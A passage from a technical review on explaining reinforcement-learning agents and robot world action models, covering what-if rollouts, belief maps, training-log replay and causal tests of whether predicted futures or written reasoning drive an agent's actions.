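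The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures made by altering successful runs with training on 140 fresh failures from the robot's own policy. The altered runs produced a gap of 0.124 between the model's average scores for successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for the fresh failures. An altered run begins the same way as a successful one, so the model can learn what changing the action did. However, only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the model's ordinary training data, so its performance in unfamiliar scenes is less certain.

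Judging each video separately can hide these faults. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, gave nine video models 319 pairs of written prompts. The prompts in each pair described the same scene with one physical detail changed, such as how hard a car brakes. A model that generates almost the same braking for both prompts can pass on each video but fail on the pair. No model scored above 52% on the pairs, and the open-source models scored near 28%. These percentages may not apply to robot models, which take motor commands instead of written prompts, but the reasons for scoring pairs still apply.

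The two films should also match in everything the action doesn't affect. If a worker at the far end of the warehouse disappears from the foil film, the supervisor may wrongly blame the robot's turn. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, tested video models by changing the scene instead of the action. They deleted, moved or resized an object or changed its mass, then checked whether the motions that depend on the change responded and the other motions stayed the same. Nine video models did poorly on both checks.

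### A check before anyone sees the films

An engineer can combine these tests into a routine.

1. Pick starting states from runs that the world model did not train on, with the kinds of foil that people are likely to ask about. Decide how much error is acceptable before seeing any results.
2. Run the fact and the foil from each state in the environment. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) saves the complete state of a simulator, gives identical copies different actions for a short interval, resumes the recorded actions, and compares the results at horizons of 1, 3 and 5. For a what-if rollout, the agent's policy should take over instead.
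3. Use the same random events in both copies to test answers about "this time", and many fresh draws to test answers about "usually".
4. Have the world model predict both branches, and score the difference between them as well as each one. If the real trips take 17 and 40 steps and the model predicts 17 and 18, it is perfect on the fact and has still missed almost all of the 23-step difference that the supervisor wants to see.
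5. Report the errors by horizon and by how rarely the agent takes the foil, with false successes and false failures counted separately.
6. Withhold any what-if rollout whose foil or horizon falls in a group that failed, or on which an ensemble disagrees widely.

The report should also state the number of tests, because thirty checks without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The display can convey this uncertainty by showing several draws, or by stating that the short aisle was blocked in three of ten runs.

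A physical robot can rarely return to exactly the same state, so the second step may be impossible outside a simulator. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It adds known random noise to a robot's actions and measures, over many separate runs, how the recorded videos change with the noise. A faithful model's videos should change in the same way. Training models to meet this condition raised the correlation between policies' success rates in the model and on a real robot arm from 0.47 to 0.79 in one setup. The comparison tests average effects, so it can't verify a what-if answer about a single occasion.

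If the display withholds films that fail, it will tend to leave out rare actions, which may be the ones an examiner cares about most. A vendor could also use a strict threshold as an excuse to hide awkward foils. The display should therefore indicate that a film is missing and why, and offer what remains reliable, such as a shorter film that stops at the last horizon to pass. However, the engineer should show a decision-driving rollout even if it is false, labelled as the robot's prediction and placed beside a film of what would really have happened in the environment, because the false prediction can be part of the reason the robot turned.

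## Recording what the agent expected as it learned

A planning robot computes its predictions before it turns, so an engineer can log them, including the false ones. An agent that learned Q-values by trial and error makes no such predictions when it acts, but false expectations can still influence its choice. If the warehouse robot happened to meet too many carts in the short aisle during training, its Q-value for that aisle will be too low, and an accurate film of the aisle won't show why. Yau and colleagues try to recover the outcomes from which an agent learned its values, which can differ from what will happen next.

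### What a Q-value hides

Their argument starts from a small decision problem. At the first state, $s_0$, action $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, and neither move earns anything. The agent then acts once more, and the episode ends with one of these rewards:

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| At $s_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| At $s_2$ | 1 | 2 |

Without discounting, the best route through either state earns 2, so both actions at $s_0$ have a Q-value of 2. Someone who sees only that number can't tell which route the agent expects to follow. By the paper's theorem, the value is ambiguous in this way in any problem with several optimal policies, so no explanation made after training is guaranteed to recover the intended route.

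The paper later describes this as a proof that "no post-hoc method could generate such explanations", which overstates the result. Someone with the whole Q-table can see that $a_0$ is worth 2 at $s_1$ and $a_1$ only 1. If they also know where each action leads, they can reconstruct the agent's greedy route by taking the best action at every state, except at $s_0$, where the actions tie. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, they can work out its choice from that rule. If it breaks them at random, there is no single intended route.

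*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the dynamics are known, the Q-function also determines the expected reward of every action in every state. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from the Q-value gives that reward. If the agent learned its values badly, the result won't match the real reward, which reveals an error but not the events that caused it.

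A Q-table loses those events. Suppose the short aisle can be clear (worth 0.87), blocked by a cart (0.68) or occupied by someone walking slowly (0.80). One robot found it clear on 70% of its training trips and blocked on 30%. Another found it clear on 36%, met a slow walker on 54% and a cart on 10%. Both averages come to 0.81, so the robots learn the same Q-value. Given the same simulator, they would also produce the same films, although only the first was often blocked by carts.

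One can infer more from an agent that has learned to pursue many goals, because it has a separate Q-value for each goal, and each Q-value gives another equation for the same unknown probabilities. In the aisle example, a second goal could supply the missing equation. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which the Q-values of a goal-conditioned agent reveal the environment's dynamics, though the conditions don't cover partially observed environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can extract a world model even from a policy, provided the agent performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals. For a single task, *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) shows how to infer dynamics from a converged value function if the values allow one to identify the next state.

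A robot with one task, a random environment and too little training will generally meet none of these conditions. For such a robot, "impossible" means that no method can in general recover its past outcomes from the finished Q-table alone. Those outcomes are still available if someone recorded them during training.

### The belief map

Yau and colleagues record them in a second table, $H$, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, $H(s,a)$ is a whole array, with one entry for every state-action pair that might follow. The entry is the expected number of visits to that pair, discounted like rewards. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, the program makes a matching update to $H$:

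$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s_t,a_t) &\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]\\
H(s_t,a_t) &\leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The array $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ has a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The first line adds the reward the agent has just earned, and the second adds a mark at the state and action that earned it.

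The map is consistent with the Q-table if multiplying every entry by the reward $R$ at that place, and adding up, gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

Take the two-route problem with $\alpha = 0.5$, and let the agent follow the route through $s_1$ twice.

| Update | New Q-value | New entries of $H$ | Entries times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, $(s_0,a_0)$ | 0 | 0.5 at $(s_0,a_0)$ | $0.5 \times 0 = 0$ |
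| First pass, $(s_1,a_0)$ | 1 | 0.5 at $(s_1,a_0)$ | $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ |
| Second pass, $(s_0,a_0)$ | 0.5 | 0.75 at $(s_0,a_0)$, 0.25 at $(s_1,a_0)$ | $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ |
| Second pass, $(s_1,a_0)$ | 1.5 | 0.75 at $(s_1,a_0)$ | $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ |

On the second pass, the array for $s_0$ takes in half of the array for $s_1$, which is how information about later events reaches earlier decisions. With more passes, both entries approach 1 and the Q-value approaches 2.

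The proof that the columns always agree is by induction. At the start, both tables contain only zeros, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds before some update. The new array is a mixture of the old array, the mark and the next state's array. Multiplied by the rewards, these become the old Q-value, the reward $r_t$ and the next state's Q-value, and their mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*)\right]$$

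which is exactly the new Q-value. The argument requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. Yau and colleagues also prove it for Monte Carlo control, which learns from the returns of finished episodes, and for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and therefore needs two maps.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the successor representation, a table of expected visits that dates from 1993 and gives the Q-value when multiplied by the rewards. Yau and colleagues added a way to keep such a table consistent with the Q-values throughout training, not only once both have converged.

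The map is a weighted count of events in which each update shrinks the weight of earlier ones. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the last ten updates to an array carry 65% of its weight. An array changes only when the agent tries the corresponding action in the corresponding state. If the warehouse robot stopped entering the short aisle in spring, its map still shows the carts that were there then. The map is out of date about the warehouse, but it still accurately shows what the robot expects because the robot's Q-value is equally out of date.

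A belief map could therefore warn the supervisor about the burnt-out bulb, which an accurate film of the jam does not do. Suppose the lamp-following robot had learned by Q-learning, with the lamp as part of its state. It has only entered the short aisle with the lamp dark at night, when the aisle was clear, so its map for that action shows a clear run. The supervisor can see that the robot is about to drive into the carts.

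### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. In their simplified blackjack, the agent can only draw a card or stop, and the cards never run out. The result of a game depends on the dealer's hand, so they added end states for going bust, winning, tying and losing. The reward then depends on the state, as the proof requires. When the agent holds 10 against the dealer's 7, its map for drawing a card shows that it expects to keep drawing until it has a high total.

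The blackjack agent that overestimated its chance of going bust had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded plays. Yau and colleagues compared it with a well-trained agent at a total of 7 against the dealer's 5, plotting a forward simulation of each agent's play beside its belief map. Only the map showed the overestimate, because a simulation deals cards at their true frequencies. At a total of 15, for instance, seven of the 13 card ranks take the player over 21, so the true chance of going bust is 54%. If four of the five recorded draws at 15 went bust, the agent would learn a chance of about 80%. A simulation would still show busts on 54% of those draws, or show none, since this agent stops before it reaches the draw.

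The paper calls these recorded outcomes "intended", even though they include going bust, which the agent was trying to avoid. A belief map records the outcomes that the agent's values are based on, without separating goals from dangers. To attribute intentions, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues instead have a person propose what the agent might want, then check the proposal against observed behaviour. This needs no access to the agent's training, but without that access it can't recover the unlucky draws behind an early stop.

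The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent saw the cart's position and motion only roughly, as one of 162 states. A simulation from an exact starting point follows the same path every time, while the belief map spreads over many more states. The simulation predicts that one run better, but the agent had to give a single value to all the starting points it couldn't tell apart, and the map shows the range of futures that went into that value.

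In the third task, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in a trip, the map overlays the outward and return journeys because it adds up visits without recording their order. It narrows to a single path as the taxi nears its goal. Subtracting one action's map from another's contrasts the fact with the foil. In one state, this showed two equally good routes, as in the two-route problem. In another, it showed that the foil would have left the taxi stuck in place.

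### Where the guarantee fails and what the map costs

If the tables start with random numbers instead of zeros, the induction has no valid first step. Yau and colleagues note that the map will eventually converge to the true visits. But poorly trained agents, which most need explaining, may stop learning long before then.

Deep Q-learning also loses the guarantee, because it replaces the Q-table with a neural network that starts with random weights. Yau and colleagues train a second network to approximate $H$, and its maps for the taxi were similar to the tabular ones but fuzzier. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to make harmful corrections or to blame the wrong party after an accident.

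An engineer could check whether the second network's output, multiplied by the rewards, matches the Q-values, but passing that check would prove little because any entry with zero reward drops out of the sum. In the warehouse only delivery earns a reward, so a map with every cart deleted could pass. The tabular map can be trusted because of how the program builds it, but the network's map isn't built that way.

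Storage is the other obstacle, because a belief map holds one number for every pair of state-action pairs, whereas a Q-table holds one for each state-action pair.

| Task | Numbers in the Q-table | Numbers in the belief map |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole (162 states, 2 actions) | 324 | 104,976 |
| Taxi (500 states, 6 actions) | 3,000 | 9 million |
| A task with a million states and 10 actions | 10 million | 100 trillion |

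Networks avoid the full table but are still large. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the belief network for the balancing pole has about 4 million weights, roughly 60 times as many as the agent's own network. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a short list of concepts instead of states. That would save space, but the map could then reproduce the Q-values only if the reward were a weighted sum of those concepts. If the list left out the lamp, the map would again not show it. In 2024, Towers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that methods of this kind scale to complex environments.

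### Agents that compute values from predicted outcomes

Deleting a belief map would not change any of the agent's actions, because the agent never consults it. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build agents that must predict outcomes in order to value an action at all:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

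The designer chooses a set of meaningful features $F$, such as fuel used or a safe landing. The network $\hat Q_F$ predicts the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. A second network, $\hat C$, turns those totals into a Q-value. The agent chooses between actions by comparing their Q-values, so a change to the predicted totals that reverses the order of the Q-values also changes its choice.

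During training, the policy and the predictions depend on each other. Lin and colleagues prove that, in a version that uses tables, the policy still converges to the best one and the predictions converge to within any chosen error. The proof requires that the features distinguish situations well enough and that the program wait long enough between refreshes of its target tables.

To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, the method multiplies the difference in each predicted total, $\Delta_i$, by a weight $W_i$. Lin and colleagues call the explanation sound if the products account for the whole gap in value:

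$$\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b) = \sum_i W_i\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose a warehouse robot's value falls by 0.01 for each expected step and by 0.1 for each expected cart. It predicts 17 steps and no carts in the long aisle, and 22.5 steps and 0.3 carts in the short one. The long aisle's value is higher by 0.085, of which 0.055 comes from the steps and 0.03 from the carts. When $\hat C$ isn't a simple weighted sum, the method takes each weight from the average slope of $\hat C$ between the two sets of predictions. It can also shorten a long list of contributions to the fewest favourable ones that outweigh all the unfavourable ones. With contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −4, it keeps only the 5, which outweighs the −4 by itself.

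The design did not reduce performance much. Over ten training runs, the agents matched standard ones at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole. In Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent.

The explanations also exposed faults in the agents. When the cart was near the right-hand edge of its track, the balancing agent pushed left, and the main reason in the explanation was the edge. In the mirror-image situation near the left-hand edge, it still preferred to push left, towards failure, and the reason in the explanation was the angle of the pole. The agent hadn't learned that the left edge was dangerous. In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had ample money to defend its bottom base but spent almost none on defending it, and lost. The agent predicted that defending would help,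 but it expected to gain more by attacking in the other lane. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

A sound explanation accounts for the preference, but its predictions may be false, and it doesn't show how the network arrived at them. For example, a robot could predict carts entirely from the lamp, and the explanation would list carts without mentioning the lamp. When an agent predicts whole imagined futures instead of a few totals, finding out whether those futures affect its action requires intervening on them.

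### Splitting expected reward by time

The totals in these explanations cover the whole future, so they don't show when anything happens. Towers and colleagues show the timing by having their agent predict the reward at each future step. The agent adds up these predictions and takes the action with the highest sum, so its choices depend on them. In training, the first prediction is adjusted to match the reward the agent actually receives, and each later one is adjusted to match the network's prediction for the same moment, made one step later. Training only the sum to match the Q-value didn't divide the total correctly among the steps, because many different divisions have the same sum.

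The researchers took agents that already played three Atari games well and retrained each one to make the more detailed predictions. In one set of runs, the new agents slightly outscored the old ones on all three games, and training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the retrained agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. These predictions describe only the retrained agent, and the original may have reached similar Q-values by expecting rewards at other times.

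Ruggeri and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train separate predictors of future events under its policy. In their taxi task, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was below 0.001 for every kind of event. The largest single errors, averaged over ten runs, reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't, so the prediction for the foil was again the less certain of the two. *TalkToAgent* needs no such training. A language model rewrites the reward function as separate components, and a simulator generates the future steps over which they are summed.

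Both methods describe how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, not what the agent experienced in training. For the underperforming blackjack agent, they would report the true chance of going bust but would not explain why the agent stops early.

The predictors that Alabdulkarim and colleagues use do learn alongside the agent, from the same experience, with one predictor for each source of reward. But their update rule differs from the agent's:

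$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Because of the maximum, each prediction is for an agent that goes on to seek out source $c$, even if $c$ is a staircase that the actual agent always avoids. The predictions therefore don't add up to the Q-value. They show which sources of reward are within reach, but not how much reward the agent expected to collect from each.

### Keeping the training log instead

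An engineer can also store the agent's experience. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, logged every update of a Q-learning agent that drove a car in a simulator. Replaying the log from the same initial table reproduces the trained Q-table exactly. If a log starts at the first update, an engineer could add the belief-map update to the replay and build the map long after training. The theorem about post-hoc explanation therefore applies only when nobody kept the records. A log grows with the length of training, not with the square of the number of states. The log for the final 1,200 episodes of the hardest task held 344,627 updates.

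Irfan and colleagues used the log to find out which bad experiences a decision depends on. On that task, the trained agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When the replay left out all the collisions, departures from the road and smaller hazards of those final episodes, the resulting agent never reached the goal. The same happened when the replay kept those events but removed their penalties.

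For single decisions, the program searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal would change the agent's choice. At one junction the agent braked and steered left, and the foil was to accelerate straight ahead. The explanation was one event in training episode 435, when going straight took the car off the road. That event lowered the value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53, and without it the agent would have gone straight. Editing a small group of events, usually just one, made the agent choose the foil in 46 of 47 decisions. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice.

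The single events may look more influential than they are, because many of the agent's decisions were close to ties. Ordinary experiences sometimes mattered as well as bad ones. For 26 of the decisions, the agent also had ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state, and removing those changed the choice in six cases.

Replay also keeps every event after the edited one fixed, whereas an agent that hadn't left the road in episode 435 might have driven differently from then on and learned from different events. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that replaying fixed logs can't in general reveal what such an agent would have learned, and gives an example in which the effect found by replay and the effect on such an agent have opposite signs. The log therefore supports the claim that the accident keeps the value of going straight low, but not the claim that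 the agent would have learned to go straight if the accident had never happened.

Exact replay of this kind needs a table, so for agents with neural networks, researchers estimate the influence of each training record. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does this for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. It measures whether learning from a record changes the network in the same direction as making a given action more likely would. It covers only the most recent batch of records, and *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea over several rounds of training. Both rank records by influence, so an engineer still has to open the top-ranked ones to find out what happened to the agent.

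## Testing whether a predicted future drives the choice

To find out whether an agent's current prediction affects its current action, someone has to change the prediction and see what happens to the action. A training log isn't enough for this, though it can show which past events led the agent to value an action as it does.

### The causal test

To call a what-if rollout faithful is to make a causal claim: the agent computed this future before it acted, and a different future would have led to a different action. We can write the agent's choice as

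$$a = f(o, v, u)$$

where $o$ is the observation, $v$ the predicted future and $u$ any random numbers the agent draws. The test has three steps.

1. Run the agent and record $o$, $v$, $u$ and the action $a$.
2. Replace $v$ with an altered future $v'$ that should favour a different action if the explanation is right. Keep $o$ and $u$ the same.
3. Run the rest of the agent and check whether $f(o, v', u)$ is the action that the explanation implies.

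At the dock, the planning robot predicts that carts may block the short aisle, and it values that aisle at 0.80 and the long one at 0.84. If an engineer deletes the carts from its predictions, the short aisle's value rises to 0.86 and the robot turns into it, although the camera image hasn't changed. The lamp-following robot has no $v$ to edit. A belief map fails the test because the agent never uses it.

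Suppose the engineer clears the real carts out of the aisle instead, and the lamp goes dark. Both robots now take the short aisle. This shows that they respond to the situation, but not that a predicted future played any part. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) use this kind of test on driving policies that write out their reasoning before they steer. If a policy changes lanes and its written reason is a fallen tree, it should drive straight on once an image editor has removed the tree. A policy that passes reacts to trees, but the written reasoning might play no part in that reaction.

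Foutter and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness is closer to the test above. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning must produce a right turn, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original choice by another route. This is stricter than the requirement for a decision-driving rollout, which only has to affect the action. Because the definition is hard to train for, they instead train a policy to keep each stage of its reasoning consistent with the others and with its action. They prove that a faithful policy must be consistent in this way, but note that consistency does not guarantee faithfulness, because a policy can write a consistent account while computing its action by another path.

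An edited future may look unlike anything the agent met in training, so the action may change merely because the input is strange. The engineer therefore needs a control edit of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as repainting the floor in the predicted frames. A single edit that leaves the action unchanged also doesn't prove that the agent ignores its predictions. Suppose a robot takes the long aisle if a lamp is lit or if it predicts a cart. When both conditions hold, deleting the predicted cart doesn't change the route, because the lit lamp is enough. The engineer should therefore repeat the test where other cues are missing or favor a different action.

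### A weaker standard: predicting what the agent will do

Some researchers use the word "faithful" for something easier to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, study the explanations that language models give of their own answers. By their definition, an explanation is faithful if reading it makes someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. They show an observer, which is another language model, one question and the answer to it, and ask how the first model will answer a similar question. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

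$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as heart disease and income, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations also helped more when they came from the model itself than from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of their own workings. But 5–15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

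The warehouse films can fully meet this standard while failing the causal one. Suppose the supervisor guesses the lamp-follower's aisle correctly 60% of the time without the films and every time with them. The score is $(1 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 1$, which counts as perfectly faithful, even though the predicted carts did not affect any of the robot's turns. The score would fall if the test included mornings with a burnt-out bulb. Mayne and colleagues sensibly draw their related questions from real records, because invented cases can be incoherent. But in the warehouse's records the lamp and the carts nearly always change together, so cases drawn from them would seldom show which one the robot follows.

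The causal standard matters when someone wants to predict what will happen under conditions the records don't cover, or to know whether the agent acted for the displayed reason. Applying it requires access to the agent's internals, which an outside observer often lacks.

### Robots that skip the video

The causal test suits world action models, which are robot policies trained to predict video together with actions, because some of them generate video before or while they choose an action. Much of the debate about these models has instead been about whether the robot needs the generated video. In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared four versions of Fast-WAM, their model that predicts video only during training. They used RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two arms, and LIBERO, a set for one arm.

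| Version | Learns to predict video | Generates video when it acts | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes, together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training on video prediction clearly helped. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Generating video at run time made little difference to the averages, so a robot can do these tasks without generating video.

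The robots that generate video may still use it, even if their average scores match those of robots that don't, because each row of the table is a separately trained policy. A warehouse could find that the lamp-follower and the planner deliver equally many crates, but the planner's turns would still depend on its predictions. The policies also differ much more on individual tasks than on average. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials, the joint version in 3% and the video-first version in 54%. For pressing a stapler, the figures were 90%, 52% and 50%. Those gaps could come from training rather than from the video, so they don't show whether the robots use it.

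Even the claim that robots can do without the video holds mainly in familiar conditions. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison on LIBERO and found the same near-tie, with 97.8% success with run-time video and 96.9% without. When they changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and layout, success was 67.7% with run-time video and 53.8% without. The gap was largest, at 69.9% against 5.9%, on tasks that the robots had seen only in videos with no record of the actions. *GlanceWAM* (2026) also reports a 7.8% benefit from run-time prediction on simulated kitchen tasks.

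Zhou and colleagues then varied how much of the video a single trained policy generated. This comes closer to the causal test because the policy stays the same. They stopped the model after the first of its ten noise-removal passes, when its input for the future frames was still pure noise, and had the action network use the internal features from that pass. Success was about as high as with all ten passes. In four tests, the best result from any larger number of passes was between 1.6 points lower and 1.8 points higher than the one-pass result. In *Faster-WAM* (2026), success fell from 73.2% at two passes to 68.3% at ten.

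Pure noise contains no information about carts or aisles, so anything useful must arise as the network processes the noise together with the current image and the instruction. The resulting features may already amount to a prediction, but a person can't watch them. Later passes turn them into a clean video while adding almost nothing to success, so an engineer who completes the video for display is showing a polished version of something the robot used in a much rougher form. Equal success doesn't prove that the actions are the same, since a robot can reach a cup by more than one path, so one has to measure the actions themselves.

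### Altering the predicted frames

In September 2026, a group led from Samsung tested whether the predicted future drives the choice of action in two policies whose action networks can read the video as the model generates it (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*). Each policy represents the scene with one slot for the current frame and two for future frames. The researchers left the current frame alone and edited the future in two ways. They corrupted its content by mixing noise into both future slots at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, while preserving the average and spread of the values. They corrupted its order by swapping the two slots during the last quarter, the last half or all of the video's generation.

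| Strongest edit | Conditions | Change in predicted actions | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise mixed into the content | Familiar and unfamiliar | Under 1% | No substantial change |
| Order reversed | Familiar | 2.3–2.4% | Down 6–11 points |
| Order reversed | Unfamiliar | 12.8–14.4% | Down 24–32 points |

The policies therefore do use the generated future, which the comparison of separately trained robots couldn't show. They also depend on it more in unfamiliar conditions, but this difference may not be due to unfamiliarity alone, because the robot and the tasks changed too. The familiar tests used a humanoid at a table, while the unfamiliar ones used the LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts.

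People who judge a film by eye look at what the frames show, such as whether the gripper holds the cup or a cart blocks the aisle. If the policy mainly uses the order of the frames, a supervisor who approves a film because every frame looks right may be checking something that hardly affects the action. In that case, the film can still drive the decision while misleading people about which part of it matters.

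The corruption was fairly mild, which limits what one can conclude from this result. Even at a strength of 0.50, much of the original content may have survived. Noise is also the kind of damage these policies should tolerate best. Zhou and colleagues note that in models of this kind the action network learns from futures at every level of noise, since that is how the video looks while it is being generated. The experiment found that blurring the content barely matters, but it did not test whether changing the content would matter, for example by replacing a predicted cart with an empty aisle, or a cup in the gripper with a cup on the floor.

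The reversal test also has a weakness. A reversed future may be unfamiliar to the policy, which would disturb its actions whatever they normally depend on. If the policy follows the frames, a reversed video of a hand approaching a cup should tend to move the hand away. Tang and colleagues report how much the actions changed but not whether they changed in the direction the reversed video implies, which is still needed to complete the test. They also caution that their models were moderate in size and that larger ones might behave differently.

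The predicted frames that matter can change during a single task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) disturbed different parts of the predicted future in a real two-armed robot. Disturbing the middle and distant future hurt progress most while the robot was searching for an object or reaching towards it. The near future mattered more during grasping and placing. An engineer who tests only the last frames during a grasp might wrongly conclude that the robot never uses them.

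### Does the action change in the right direction?

Two studies of written reasoning show why the direction of the change matters. Both used DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Because this reasoning is text, it is easier to edit precisely than video. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) inverted the action stated in the reasoning, including whether the gripper should close on its target. The robot's approach changed by only 0.1 mm on average, which was indistinguishable from no change. Its gripper command differed from the original in 18.8% of the short action sequences. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish had a larger effect on both measures. Without this control, the 18.8% might have looked like evidence that the robot acts on what it writes.

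*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a strong effect in the same policy. The researchers swapped the object names in the instruction, and the robot's success rate fell. They then replaced the robot's reasoning with the reasoning it writes when the instruction is correct. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, although the robot still had the wrong instruction.

The results may be compatible. When the reasoning was inverted, the robot still had a correct instruction and a camera image, which could determine the action without the reasoning. The experiment with the corrupted instruction used tasks where only language specifies the goal, and the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. The policy would then resemble the robot that goes round for either a lamp or a predicted cart. If so, whether an explanation is faithful can depend on the situation as well as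 the agent, and an engineer should test it in situations like the one the supervisor asked about.

### Failures that the robot predicted

In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions avoids the failures it can predict. Their policy generates video together with each short sequence of actions. They decoded the video every time the policy planned and compared it with what the camera recorded after the robot acted.

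In 19 of 20 failures drawn at random from RoboTwin scenes like those in training, the policy had correctly predicted the scene that followed, including the failure. For example, it predicted that the gripper would never release a block, or that blocks would be stacked in the wrong order, and then carried out the actions that led there. In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, 13 of 20 failures came from how the policy perceived the scene. Either the predicted video differed from what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object, as the policy had predicted.

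A larger comparison supports this contrast. In familiar scenes, the success rate stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the worst predictions. In changed scenes, it fell from 85% for the most accurate predictions to 27% for the least accurate. Failure could make later frames harder to predict, so Sidorov and colleagues also grouped the episodes by their first 100 steps alone. In changed scenes, episodes with accurate early predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. But this is a correlation, and an unfamiliar table could make both the predicted video and the actions worse without either affecting the other.

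Nothing in the policy compares the predicted scene with the goal and rejects a bad one, so the 19 failures don't show that the robot knew better and went ahead regardless. The policy learned from demonstrations to generate a video and actions that belong together. When it goes wrong, it can generate a video of a badly stacked tower along with the actions that build one. The video might have caused the wrong actions, the actions might have shaped the video, or both might stem from a misread instruction. Any of these would produce the same 19 videos, so we can't tell from these cases whether the predicted future drove the choice. They do show that an accurate prediction of failure was not enough to prevent it. The sample is also small, and each prediction covers only the next few movements, so a mistake may already be under way by the time it is predicted.

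A separate test checks whether the actions shape the video. *ChangeWAM* (2026) describes a model with an optional pathway from actions to video. Starting from the same images, instruction and noise, the researchers gave the model either a recorded sequence of actions or the same sequence with every arm movement halved. With the pathway off, the two videos were bit-for-bit identical in all 160 comparisons. With it on, they always differed. A video from the model without the pathway could still influence what the robot does, but it doesn't predict what a particular action would lead to. It would be useless as a what-if rollout, because the model would produce the same video for every foil.

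A predicted future can also contain useful information that the robot doesn't use. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) examined a model that proposes several actions and has a component for scoring them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical readout of a network's internal values, to rank the proposals from their predicted futures. Over eleven sets of simulated kitchen tests, the probe's ranking had an average correlation of 0.19 with how the proposals turned out, compared with 0.01 for the model's own scores. The predicted futures therefore contained weak information about the outcomes that the scoring component did not use. Similarly, finding a cart in an agent's predicted future doesn't show that the cart affected the agent's choice.

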